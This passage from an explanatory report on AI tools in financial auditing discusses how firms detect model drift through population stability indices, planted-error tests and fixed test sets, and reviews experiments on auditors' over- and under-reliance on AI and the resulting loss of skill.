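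A formal significance test does not solve this, because in a large dataset it flags even very small shifts. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.15%). Ledgers are often that large, so the test would raise an alarm at almost every client. Potgieter's group proposes that the user first decide how large a shift is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any bin, and then test whether the data exceed it. The ten-point shifts in the earlier example would fail that test.

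The PSI also cannot be calculated properly when a bin is empty in one of the two periods, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This is common in ledgers. A new accounting system that posts under a new user name creates a category with an expected share of zero, which makes the PSI infinite. The firm can merge categories, or it can replace the zero with a small number, but then the result depends on the number it picks.

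#### What the index misses

The PSI measures only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), so pure concept drift leaves it unchanged. For example, when IFRS 16 changed the right answers for leases, each bin could still have held the same share of the data.

The PSI can also stay near zero while recall falls sharply. In the example where recall fell from 80% to 52%, only 40 of 100,000 entries had taken a new form. Even if all 40 had moved from the smallest size bin to the largest, the PSI would have been about 0.000001, or roughly 1/90,000 of the alert level.

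Solozobov (2026) illustrated the problem in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and monitored it until 2018 with four measures that need no outcomes, including the PSI of the inputs and of the model's scores. When he reversed up to 25% of the recorded outcomes and left the inputs alone, none of the four measures changed. This result was certain because the measures don't use outcomes, so the experiment illustrates the limit but adds no evidence for it.

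Solozobov's unaltered data are more informative. The PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, twice the level at which a bank might rebuild its model. This proves the borrowers had changed, but not that the model had become worse at ranking them. From 2012, all four measures were already over their thresholds, so the combined alert level could not rise any further when he added heavy noise to the inputs.

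A firm could avoid a permanent alarm by comparing each year with the year before, but it might then miss slow drift. If the shares in the example move from 40/30/30 to 30/30/40 the next year, the PSI is 0.058 against the previous year and 0.241 against the original shares. Both year-on-year values are below 0.1, but the combined change is close to the level for rebuilding. A firm therefore needs to compare each year with both the previous year and the original shares.

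*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that any method of estimating a model's accuracy on new data without outcomes, however elaborate, must assume something about the kind of change. Suppose a company posts more large entries than last year. It may be doing more large deals, or someone may be making more false entries, which tend to be large. The distribution of entry sizes could be the same in both cases, but the tool's precision would differ.

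### Planting errors

A firm can create cases where it knows the right answer by running a planted-error test. It copies a client's ledger, introduces errors into a few entries, runs the tool on the copy, and counts how many of those entries the tool flags. This measures recall directly, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

Suppose the firm plants 30 errors and treats 19 or fewer catches as an alarm. If the tool catches each error independently with probability r, its recall, then the chance of an alarm is:

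P(19 or fewer) = Σ C(30, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 19

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 30. At a recall of 80%, the tool catches 24 errors on average, and the chance of a false alarm is 2.6%. If recall has fallen to 60%, the average is 18 and the chance of an alarm is 71%, so the firm would still miss this large decline more than a quarter of the time. Smaller declines are harder to detect, as the same calculation shows for three sizes of test:

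| Errors planted | Alarm if the tool catches | False alarm at 80% recall | Alarm at 70% recall | Alarm at 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 15% | 37% |
| 30 | 19 or fewer | 2.6% | 27% | 71% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 3.4% | 70% | over 99% |

Running the test twice, with 30 fresh errors each time, would detect a fall to 60% about nine times in ten. But a firm that ran the test every quarter on a tool that had not drifted would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

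The errors must also differ from one another. Thirty copies of the same pattern would probably all pass or all fail, so the firm would learn little more from them than from one. Suppose instead that the firm plants six errors of each of five types, and the tool stops detecting one type altogether while still catching 80% of the others. The total would then trigger the alarm only 54% of the time, so a firm that looks only at the total could easily miss the failure. The count for that type would make the failure obvious, because zero out of six would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 tests if recall were still 80%.

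#### Who decides what an error looks like?

The result depends heavily on which errors the firm plants. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic ledger of 51,076 transactions at a fictional garden-tool company and added 573 anomalies derived from four standard journal entry tests. For one group, they changed the account and the user on entries from the 1,000 largest amounts. For another, they changed the user on cash payments above €1,500. This is a sensible way to make realistic errors, but it produces the frauds that auditors already look for.

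Drift often comes from frauds that nobody has thought of yet. In the example of the 100 bad entries, a firm that planted only the old form would still measure recall of about 80%, and the tool would pass the test 97% of the time.

Errors of the same type can be easier or harder to find. In their comparison of nine detectors, Gronewald and colleagues planted extreme amounts and payment periods at three levels of difficulty, from five times a very high value in the ledger at the easiest level to the value itself at the hardest. They also made the unusual pairs of accounts harder to detect. On one client's ledger, a detector that compares each entry with its nearest neighbours found 36 fewer anomalies among its top 100 entries at the hardest level than at the easiest, although the detector itself had not changed. A firm that plants harder errors each year could therefore mistake the added difficulty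 for drift, so it should keep some errors comparable from test to test and report new, harder ones separately.

### Rerunning solved cases

A fixed test set is a collection of cases with known answers that the firm reruns after every update. For a tool that finds leases, it might contain 300 contracts in which specialists have identified every lease. The FRC suggests testing tools on ordinary cases, edge cases, diverse cases and cases that target known weaknesses. It also says a firm may recertify a tool for reasons including updates that materially alter performance, observed problems and the passage of time. With version control, which records what changed and when, the firm knows when to rerun the set.

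This method suits tools built on language models, where a supplier's update may change the answers. It works best if the firm compares individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version found 90 of 100 known leases and the new one finds 91. The new version may have gained seven leases in ordinary rental agreements and lost six in logistics contracts. Losing those six would be a serious decline for the audit of a haulage company. Because answers also vary at random, the firm would need several runs to confirm that the six losses are real.

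A fixed test set can detect changes in the tool but not in the world. A scoring model that nobody has retrained will give the same scores to the same old entries, even if it no longer works on current ledgers. The firm has to add recent cases, and to correct old answers when accounting rules change. It should also withhold some cases from the people who write the prompts, because they may adjust the tool until it passes the test without improving it elsewhere.

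### Parallel work and second models

In a parallel run, auditors do the same work with the tool and by hand, then compare the results. The FRC notes that when a firm releases a tool to a limited number of teams before certification, those teams often do a full parallel run. Drift mostly appears later, so to detect it a firm would have to keep doing a sample of the work by hand after the tool is in general use.

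Sampling works well when the items of interest are common. If a quarter of a client's contracts contain leases, 80 contracts read by hand will include about 20, enough to expose a serious fall in recall. Sampling works badly for fraud, where bad entries are rare. In the example where the tool missed 48 bad entries, they were among 99,000 it had not flagged. An auditor who examined 300 of those at random would miss all 48 about 86% of the time, and would have to examine about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

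A cheaper method is to run a second model and track how often the two disagree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes disagreement between models as a common monitoring tool. Suppose two detectors shared 700 of their 1,000 highest-scoring entries last year but share only 450 this year. At least one of them now ranks the ledger differently, and the auditor can examine the entries on which they disagree. The fall in agreement does not show whether either detector is worse, or which one.

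Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models can miss the same thing. Solozobov lists this as the main weakness of the method but did not test it. For example, all nine detectors that Gronewald and colleagues compared largely missed the never-used contra accounts, and eight of them had received the same version of the data. A second model is therefore a better check if it uses different features, such as the link between a payment and its invoice, than if it only uses a different algorithm.

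### Small samples and confidential data

A single client supplies little evidence of drift. Thirty planted errors are too few to detect a modest decline, and a small company may have too few contracts for a useful manual sample. Pooling data from several clients would help, but auditors owe them confidentiality. The four real ledgers in Gronewald and colleagues' comparison of nine detectors came from DATEV, a German supplier of accounting software. Although DATEV had anonymised the ledgers, the researchers could not share them with others.

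A firm may not need to pool the ledgers for planted-error tests, because each team can report only how many errors it planted and how many the tool caught. With 20 clients and 30 errors each, a tool with 80% recall catches 480 of 600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If recall fell to 75% at every client, the average would drop to 450, three standard deviations lower, and the firm would very probably detect the change. The same fall at a single client would almost certainly go unnoticed.

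But a problem at one client may not show up in the total. If recall falls to 30% at one of the 20 clients and stays at 80% elsewhere, the tool still catches 465 errors on average, which would usually not trigger an alarm set at a similar false-alarm rate. That client's own result, about 9 out of 30, would clearly show the drop. The firm therefore needs the total to detect gradual drift in the tool and each client's count to detect a change at that client.

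Schreyer, Hemati and colleagues tested federated learning, a form of shared training that may improve anomaly detection. It does not supply right answers, so a firm would still need planted errors or solved cases to know whether the shared model had drifted.

### Learning from auditors' own labels

Auditors regularly provide some answers when they mark each flagged entry as a problem or dismiss it. A firm might use these labels to measure the tool and to retrain it. The labels cover only the entries that the tool flagged, so they can reveal a change in precision but not in recall.

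Retraining on an auditor's reviews can also make a tool worse at finding one type of anomaly while its overall results improve. Gronewald and colleagues simulated a model that learned from such reviews. In one of three repetitions, the top 100 entries in the initial ranking included 46 anomalies with high amounts and 15 that used a shadow bank account. When the model retrained as the reviews went on, the 100 entries reviewed included only 9 anomalies with high amounts but 55 that used the shadow account. The total number of anomalies found rose from 64 to 70, so a firm that counted only successful flags would have concluded that the tool had improved.

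Unlike the simulated auditor in that study, real auditors make mistakes. The study's model places entries in an abstract space and scores each one by its distance from a centre. Training pulls entries labelled normal toward the centre and pushes those labelled anomalous away from it. If an auditor wrongly dismisses a disguised payment, retraining therefore tends to lower its score and the scores of similar payments. Next year the tool may not flag such payments, leaving the auditor no chance to correct the mistake. The tool's measured precision may even rise, because it flags fewer of the entries that auditors dismiss.

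A firm can reduce this risk by having a second auditor review a sample of dismissals, without seeing the first auditor's decision, before the labels enter the training data. It can also add some randomly chosen entries to the review list, so that the labels do not come only from the entries the model ranks highest. Planted errors used to test the tool must stay out of the training data, or the tool will learn to recognise them.

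## When do auditors rely on a tool too much, and when too little?

Tests on planted errors and solved cases measure how well a tool works on its own, but catching a misstatement also depends on what the auditor does with the tool's output. Regulators have warned that auditors may trust advanced tools too much, but several well-known experiments found that auditors gave AI evidence too little weight.

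### Errors of omission, errors of commission and algorithm aversion

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is an influential study of automation bias. Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, people without the aid did better than people who had it. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events it had not flagged, and errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

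An auditor makes an error of commission by accepting a summary that the contract contradicts, and an error of omission by overlooking a problematic entry because the tool gave it a low score. Participants in the flight task could find a missed event by looking at their instruments, but an auditor would have to search thousands of unflagged entries. Omissions are therefore probably harder to avoid in an audit, though the flight experiment cannot show how common they are there.

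Auditors can also under-rely on a tool, giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of a paper on an experiment described below, summarises the psychological research. In one study, people forecasting share prices gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from a person. In another, people predicting students' performance preferred their own judgement to an algorithm's, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was more accurate. Some researchers think this happens because people expect computers to be perfect, so a single visible error damages their trust in a computer more than in a human adviser.

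### Why would an auditor stop checking?

When a tool is rarely wrong, checking its output rarely finds an error. Suppose a tool misreads one contract in 200 and each check takes ten minutes. An auditor will spend about 33 hours checking, on average, for every error found. The chance of finding no error in the first 100 contracts is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, so most auditors would do almost 17 hours of checking without any sign that it was useful. It would be natural for them to pay less attention to the next hundred.

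Time budgets make this worse. If one missed error could lead to a material misstatement, it may be worth spending 33 hours to find it. But an auditor who does the checking goes over budget now, while a missed error mostly harms investors and the firm, perhaps years later. An auditor can therefore have good personal reasons to check less than the audit requires.

Auditors may also rely too much on tools built on language models because these tools write fluently whether or not the content is correct. A junior colleague who is unsure about a lease clause may hesitate or leave a question in the margin, but a language model may present a fabricated clause as confidently as a real one, so the auditor loses a cue about what to check.

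People may also feel less responsible for work they did not do themselves. Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own "psychological ownership" and trace it to controlling the thing, knowing it closely, and investing time and effort in it. An auditor who receives a finished tool from a central team may have done none of these.

Accounting researchers were concerned about passive reliance long before the current AI tools. *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior* (Glover, Prawitt and Spilker, 1997) examined inappropriate reliance on decision aids and the aids' effect on what users learn. Swinney (1999) studied how auditors used the output of an expert system, an early form of AI, when they evaluated a bank's reserves for bad loans. The early draft on complex estimates argues that research on decision aids such as checklists does not apply to AI, because a checklist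 guides the auditor's own judgement while an AI system produces evidence. That distinction is less clear for current tools, because an assistant that drafts a working paper both supplies evidence and guides the auditor's judgement about it.

### A fraud warning in an inherited chart

*Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of ownership among auditors. It is a draft of an article that the *Journal of Accounting Research* published in September 2025. The researchers asked 173 audit seniors in the Netherlands, who had an average of 4.5 years' experience, to judge whether the sales figure of a fictional sporting goods business was reasonable.

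Most participants received five line charts. Four of these supported the reported growth in sales. The fifth showed that non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen sharply, which can be a sign of fraud. The charts were the same for everyone who received them, but the story behind them differed:

- The "developed" group read that they had spent 20 hours preparing the charts. They also answered questions about how they would do it and drew one of the harmless charts themselves.
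- The "inherited" group read that a colleague named Sam had made the charts.
- The "memo" group also read that Sam had made them, and received Sam's short memo on the data sources and the hours spent.

Another 34 participants received the same figures without charts. All participants read that their work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

| | Developed (35 people) | Inherited (34) | Inherited with memo (70) |
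|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more testing | 54% | 26% | 34% |
| Would look into the warning sign or tell their manager about it | 37% | 21% | 47% |
| Mentioned the warning sign when asked afterwards | 31% | 29% | 46% |

The difference between 54% and 26% is statistically significant (p = 0.01). That p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test gives about 0.02. The estimate is still imprecise because the groups are small, and a standard calculation puts the true difference between about 6 and 50 percentage points.

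The memo's effect depends on the measure. With the memo, the share who wanted more testing rose from 26% to 34%, but the change is not significant (p = 0.21, one-tailed), and the same calculation gives a range from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 26. The memo group was less likely to want more testing than the group that had "developed" the charts (p = 0.05). But 47% of the memo group would have looked into the warning sign or told their manager, compared with 21% of those who inherited the charts without a memo, a significant difference (p < 0.01, one-tailed).

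NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), describes the 34% as "substantially better" than the 26%, which the draft's own test does not support. It also reports that 54% of those who developed the charts wanted more work done and went to their manager or the client. In the draft, the 54% covers any kind of further testing, and only 37% would have followed up the warning sign itself. Some of the 54% were therefore probably being cautious in general and had not identified the sign of possible fraud.

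On that narrower measure, the gap between auditors who developed a test and those who inherited one shrinks to 37% against 21%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The evidence that inheriting a test makes auditors less sceptical therefore comes mainly from the difference in the two groups' wish for more testing.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to ownership. On a scale from 0 to 10, the "developed" group rated their sense of owning the charts at 4.7 and the "inherited" group at 3.6 (p = 0.06), and a stronger sense of ownership was linked to more testing. Neither trust in the charts nor the ability to see the problem explains the result. The groups were about equally confident that the charts were reliable, and they did not differ significantly in how many people mentioned the warning sign afterwards.

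Ownership explains the memo's effect less well, because on average the memo did not increase participants' sense of ownership. It made a clear difference to follow-up only among participants with above-average empathy scores, where 55% of those with the memo followed up, compared with 11% of those without it. Among the others, the figures were 38% and 33%. The researchers suggest that empathetic readers imagined Sam's effort and felt some ownership of the result. This is possible, but the finding comes from splitting small groups in half, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

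The comparison with the group without charts may be the most important one for audit tools. Of the auditors who had only the figures, 53% would have followed up the warning sign, against 21% of those who inherited the charts (p < 0.01), even though the charts contained the warning. One possible reason is that the auditors without charts had to work through the data. They spent about 759 seconds on it, compared with 535 for those who had "developed" the charts, and opened the underlying figures more often.

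This study tested data analytics, and the charts did not require AI. Li and colleagues expect the effect to extend to AI tools, which auditors will nearly always inherit from a central team, but they did not test this. The "developed" group also spent only a few minutes working on the charts. Auditors who had actually spent 20 hours on them might have felt much more ownership.

### Experiments in which auditors discounted AI

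Li's experiment did not test whether auditors treat a person's warning differently from a machine's. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Man Versus Machine* and found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the evidence against it came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

In the experiment described in the early draft, 170 seniors from Big Four firms, with an average of four years' experience, audited a fictional bank's loan loss allowance. This is the amount the bank sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. A bank expects to lose less on a loan if the property securing it is worth more, so high property values reduce the allowance and raise profit. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm had used three property price indices, while the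 bank had used only the two that produced the highest values.

Half the participants read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from an AI system named Amadeus. The reports were identical, and both versions described the source as approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the "structured" version, the bank applied market data uniformly, while in the other, its loan officers used their own judgement and various methods.

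The proposed correction shows how much weight the auditors gave their own firm's evidence. An auditor who accepted it completely would propose the full $28 million, and one who sided with the bank would propose nothing:

Weight on the firm's evidence = proposed correction ÷ $28 million

| | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank used a structured method | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |
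| Bank relied on loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |

When the bank's method looked structured, the auditors gave the AI system's evidence little more than half the weight they gave the specialist's (p < 0.01). When the bank relied on its loan officers, the source made no significant difference. The auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whichever source opposed it. But this higher rating reduced their corrections more when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. Aversion seems to have changed how they weighed the two sides without changing how they judged the bank's case on its own.

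The claim that the effect depends on the bank's method is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded 29 of 199 participants who could not correctly recall the evidence source or the bank's method. With everyone included, the interaction between source and method was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Excluding inattentive participants reduces noise, as the draft explains, but it can also make the remaining groups less comparable, because whether people remember a detail may depend on which version they read.

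It is also unclear how much of the discount was unreasonable. Participants who received the AI system's evidence were more concerned about the source's expertise and thought it would be harder to persuade the client with that evidence. The discount remained after the researchers adjusted for each concern. However, only 4% of participants had ever worked with AI on an audit, and some caution toward an unfamiliar source is sensible, even if the firm has approved it. The Big Four have since put AI into ordinary audit work, which may have reduced this caution, or increased it if auditors have seen the tools make mistakes.

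A possible remedy is to let auditors give the system input. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examined how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for fair value estimates, and whether their sense of control matters. The idea resembles the ownership theory in Li's experiment, in which control is one way people come to feel that a test is their own.

#### Aversion as self-protection

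Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, argue instead that experienced auditors feel threatened when their firms praise digital skills they lack, and protect themselves by dismissing advice that depends on those skills. The participants mostly ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest.

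The researchers asked some participants to write about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. All then assessed a discount rate proposed by a client's management. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a small change in the rate can change that value a lot. For example, an asset that earns £10 million a year indefinitely is worth £100 million at 10% (10 ÷ 0.10), but £125 million at 8%. In every version of the case, management's rate was aggressive and a valuation specialist said so. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

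Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skill did neither. *Study*, a University of Illinois article by Moone (2026), reports that because this comparison couldn't show whether one exercise helped or the other did harm, the researchers ran a second experiment with a neutral exercise, in which participants wrote about their commute. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave more weight to AI-based advice than the neutral group did.

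This is good evidence that auditors can discount AI advice because of their own state of mind as well as the advice itself. The participants were experienced professionals from Dutch audit firms who worked on paper under supervision. But the specialist was right in every version, so more reliance always counted as an improvement. The same exercise might also make auditors more willing to accept AI-based advice that is wrong, and a firm would need to know whether it does before adopting the exercise.

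#### Other signs that context matters

Auditors also distinguish between algorithms that learn from new information and algorithms that stay the same. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford asked experienced auditors to assess a patent's valuation with help from one or the other. According to Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), the more uncertain the estimate, the more the auditors favoured the learning algorithm. A second experiment, with business graduates acting as company managers, had the same result.

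This preference may be reasonable, because an algorithm that learns can adapt to concept drift. But an algorithm that keeps changing needs more frequent testing, and the firm has fewer reliable answers to test it against when estimates are very uncertain. Auditors may therefore prefer a learning tool most when its errors are hardest to find.

Auditors may also avoid relying on a tool they consider accurate if they expect reviewers to rate the work lower. In two experiments described in the Journal of Accountancy, experienced auditors acted as external reviewers and rated work done with data analytics as lower in quality than traditional work, even though both provided the same level of assurance. The researchers' analysis suggested that the reviewers were judging quality by how much effort the work seemed to have taken.

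Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes another experiment that points toward too much reliance. Auditors learned what the engagement partner, the senior auditor in charge, thought of previous audits. When the partner considered those audits too sceptical, auditors who believed their analytics tool was more sophisticated than others gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner. Auditors who believed the same tool was less sophisticated did not. A tool's reputation may therefore make it easier for auditors to reach the conclusion their superior wants.

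### Do the findings really conflict?

Most of these experiments could not have detected over-reliance on a wrong output, so they conflict less than they appear to. In Li's experiment, the chart contained a real warning sign. In Commerford's, the AI system's evidence revealed a possible bias in the bank's figures, and in Peecher's, the specialist's criticism was sound. An auditor who accepted every output without thinking would have done very well in all three. The experiments show that auditors sometimes give good evidence too little weight, but the same auditors might still accept a hallucinated lease clause.

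Differences in experience do not explain much of the variation. Participants in Li's and Commerford's experiments had similar experience, averaging 4.5 and 4.0 years. Within Li's sample, inheriting the charts reduced follow-up only among people with more experience of data visualisation, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made auditors more alert. A few minutes of writing changed how even the highly experienced auditors in Peecher's study reacted to AI. None of these studies compared new recruits with senior staff on the same task, so they cannot show who is more at risk.

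Whether the tool agrees with the client probably matters more. In Commerford's and Peecher's experiments, auditors who accepted the AI-based evidence had to challenge the client. In Li's, auditors who followed up the one troubling chart had to spend more time on an audit that was about to exceed its budget. In all three cases, auditors could avoid the conflict or extra work by giving the evidence less weight. If auditors lean toward the answer that lets them finish, they will under-rely on a tool that contradicts the client and over-rely on one that wrongly supports the client. The study of partners' preferences fits this explanation, although it concerned pressure from inside the firm.

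Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, because Commerford's participants gave the human specialist's evidence 71% or more of the possible weight, even though it was just as inconvenient. A better test would vary the source of the evidence and whether it supported the client, and would include cases where the evidence was wrong. If aversion to machines is the main cause, auditors should discount the AI system's evidence whether or not it supports the client, but if convenience is the main cause, they should readily accept evidence that does.

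The experiments with auditors also provide little evidence about what happens when a tool flags nothing. Li's participants had the warning on their screens, and Commerford's and Peecher's received explicit advice. None of them had to decide whether to examine an entry that a tool had given a low score. The evidence for errors of omission described here therefore comes mainly from a simulated flight task, although these errors become the most dangerous ones in an audit when a tool's recall falls.

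An auditor can trust a tool too little and too much at the same time, perhaps because some of its errors are visible and others are not. In the first example of a scoring model, the auditor saw 360 false alarms but none of the ten problematic entries that the model missed. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that the false alarms will lower trust in the model's flags. Li and colleagues cite other work indicating that false positives can discourage auditors from acting sceptically. The auditor may therefore dismiss the 40 good flags too quickly, but still assume that the unflagged entries are safe because no visible errors have reduced trust in the low scores.

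This prediction combines separate findings, and testing it would require an experiment that measures both reactions in the same people. It suggests that a single question such as "Do you trust the tool?" is too crude. A firm would learn more by asking how often auditors wrongly dismiss flags and how often they look for problems the tool did not flag.

### From a fictional client to a live audit

All the main experiments with auditors used fictional clients, which let the researchers show everyone the same evidence and assign people to groups at random. They could therefore identify what caused a difference between the groups. Causes are harder to identify in live audits, because the auditors who use a tool most may also have better data or easier clients.

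The effects may be larger or smaller in real work. The participants did not face a client they had known for years, a regulator's inspection or a lawsuit. Some of these pressures would make them more careful, while others would make them more willing to accept the client's figure. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them look harder for a problem.

A single session also cannot show how reliance changes with use. Vigilance probably declines over hundreds of uneventful checks, but Li's participants had one client and one warning sign, and saw the charts only once. If automation bias develops slowly, an experiment lasting less than an hour would miss most of it. Algorithm aversion could look stronger in a single session than after a year of use, if it stems partly from unfamiliarity.

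A limited search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 also found no completed study of how auditors rely on text written by generative AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments in which some auditors would do a task about loan loss allowances and others would have generative AI do it. The experiments would measure the effect on motivation and on judgement in a later task, but not whether auditors notice mistakes in the AI's answer.

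The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a survey of experienced auditors at a German Big Four firm about an AI system that links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure requirements. The researchers asked whether the auditors thought the system improved quality and efficiency. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these auditors could draw on their work with a real tool. But auditors cannot report omissions they failed to notice, so a survey of this kind could find high satisfaction with a tool that was missing disclosures.

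## What happens when a weakening model meets a trusting auditor?

The experiments on reliance kept the tool's quality fixed, and the studies of drift did not include auditors. In a real audit, the tool's quality and the auditor's scrutiny can decline at the same time, and the combined damage is larger than the sum of what each decline would cause alone.

### How the two failures multiply

Suppose a tool catches a share r of the problems in a company's records, and the auditor's other work catches a share h of the problems the tool missed. The share that escapes both is:

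Share missed = (1 − r) × (1 − h)

If the tool's recall is 80% and the auditor finds half of what it misses, 20% × 50%, or 10%, of the problems go undetected. If recall falls to 52%, as in the earlier example, and the auditor has come to trust the tool and finds only 20% of what it misses, 48% × 80%, or about 38%, of the problems go undetected.

| | Tool catches (r) | Auditor catches of the rest (h) | Share missed | Audit risk |
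|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Only the tool weakens | 52% | 50% | 24% | 9.6% |
| Only the auditor weakens | 80% | 20% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Both weaken | 52% | 20% | 38.4% | 15.4% |

The last column shows the audit risk that the audit risk model gives when the share missed is used as the detection risk, with the same inherent risk (80%) and control risk (50%) as in the earlier example. The auditor in that example was willing to accept an audit risk of at most 5%, and only the first row meets that limit.

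The weaker tool alone adds 14 percentage points to the share missed, and the weaker auditor alone adds 6. With both, the share missed is 38.4% (last row), because the weaker tool multiplies the misses by 2.4 and the weaker auditor multiplies them by 1.6. Adding the two increases would give only 30%.

The effect of a weaker auditor therefore depends on how well the tool works. While the tool catches 80% of problems, the fall in h lowers overall detection by 6 points, but once the tool catches only 52%, the same fall lowers it by 14.4 points. A firm can lose much of its auditors' ability to find problems unaided and hardly notice while its tools work well.

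All these numbers are illustrative. Using the share missed as the detection risk is a simplification, because a material misstatement may consist of many entries. The formula also applies only if the auditor acts on every correct flag. If the auditor dismisses one correct flag in ten, the share missed in the first row rises from 10% to 18%.

The formula is exact if h is measured on the problems the tool missed. A firm is more likely to know how well its auditors find problems in general. Using that figure assumes independence, meaning that the tool's misses are no harder for a person to find than other problems, but they may well be harder. Suppose half the problems are obvious and half are well disguised. The tool catches all the obvious ones and 60% of the disguised ones, while an auditor working alone would catch 80% and 20%. The average catch rates are still 80% for the tool and 50% for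 the auditor, which suggests that 10% of problems escape both. But everything the tool misses is disguised, so the auditor finds only a fifth of it, and 16% escape.

### Loss of skill

The share of errors that auditors catch can fall because they stop looking, or because they look but no longer know what to look for. A firm might correct the first problem by giving auditors a clear instruction and enough time, but lost knowledge takes much longer to rebuild.

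The theory of technology dominance, which the accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton developed for an earlier generation of AI and published in 1998, tries to explain how that knowledge is lost. According to *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022), it aims to explain when professionals rely on intelligent systems and how this may affect their own decision-making in the long run. *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025) says the theory predicts that people rely on a system more when the task is complex, when they know the system well and when it matches how they think, and less when they are expert at the task. It also predicts that reliance erodes expertise, which implies a loop, since less expert users will rely on the system even more.

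Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, looked for this long-term effect at three international audit firms whose support systems gave auditors different amounts of guidance. Without using the system, the auditors listed the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Those who normally used a system with little guidance listed more of the relevant risks.

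That task is fairly close to h, because finding what a tool missed also means working without its prompts. But each system belonged to a particular firm, so differences in recruitment, training or clients could also explain the result. Dowling and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the systems were much older than today's AI tools.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite two other findings that support the same conclusion. Seow found that novices who had to search on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. Asatiani and co-authors found that people who had done a task with a system could no longer do it themselves after the system was discontinued.

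#### Reviewing work one never learned to do

Experienced auditors can lose a skill through disuse, and new recruits may never acquire it. A junior auditor who has never read contracts to find leases can easily compare each lease on the tool's list with its contract. But to notice that a logistics contract is missing from the list, the auditor must know that such a contract can contain a lease, which people usually learn by reading many contracts.

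According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution* (Samiolo, Spence and Toh, 2024) raises this problem. Juniors develop judgement by thinking through low-value tasks, and they later need that experience to use AI on more demanding ones.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or managers and two technology specialists, most of them at Big Four firms. The researchers did not observe any loss of competence, but interviewees saw a risk that early-career auditors who depend too heavily on AI would lose competence permanently. One Big Four partner thought the skills for repetitive work could become obsolete without harm, because juniors were learning so many technical skills instead. The same partner also said that auditors need experience of the manual process and would lose experience if AI took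 over work involving high judgement.

The interviewees were fairly confident that firms could manage the risk by keeping tools narrow and mostly optional. That is weak reassurance now that firms are introducing agents for large parts of an audit. Partners also have an interest in the tools succeeding, and they would struggle to notice a loss of skill while the tools are still running.

Junior auditors' accounts suggest that a firm's habits affect how confident they feel challenging AI. *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a thesis based on interviews and written answers from seven junior auditors in Sweden, found that they felt confident where their firm kept encouraging questions. Where guidance ended with their induction, confidence depended on the person. Seven people are too few to show how common either situation is.

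### Loss of motivation

An auditor may also keep the skill but lose the motivation to use it. Holmstrom and Peters base their proposed experiments on self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated by their work when it gives them control over what they do, a sense of competence, and connection with others. They expect generative AI to reduce all three, because the auditor makes fewer decisions, learns less from practice, and asks a machine instead of a colleague.

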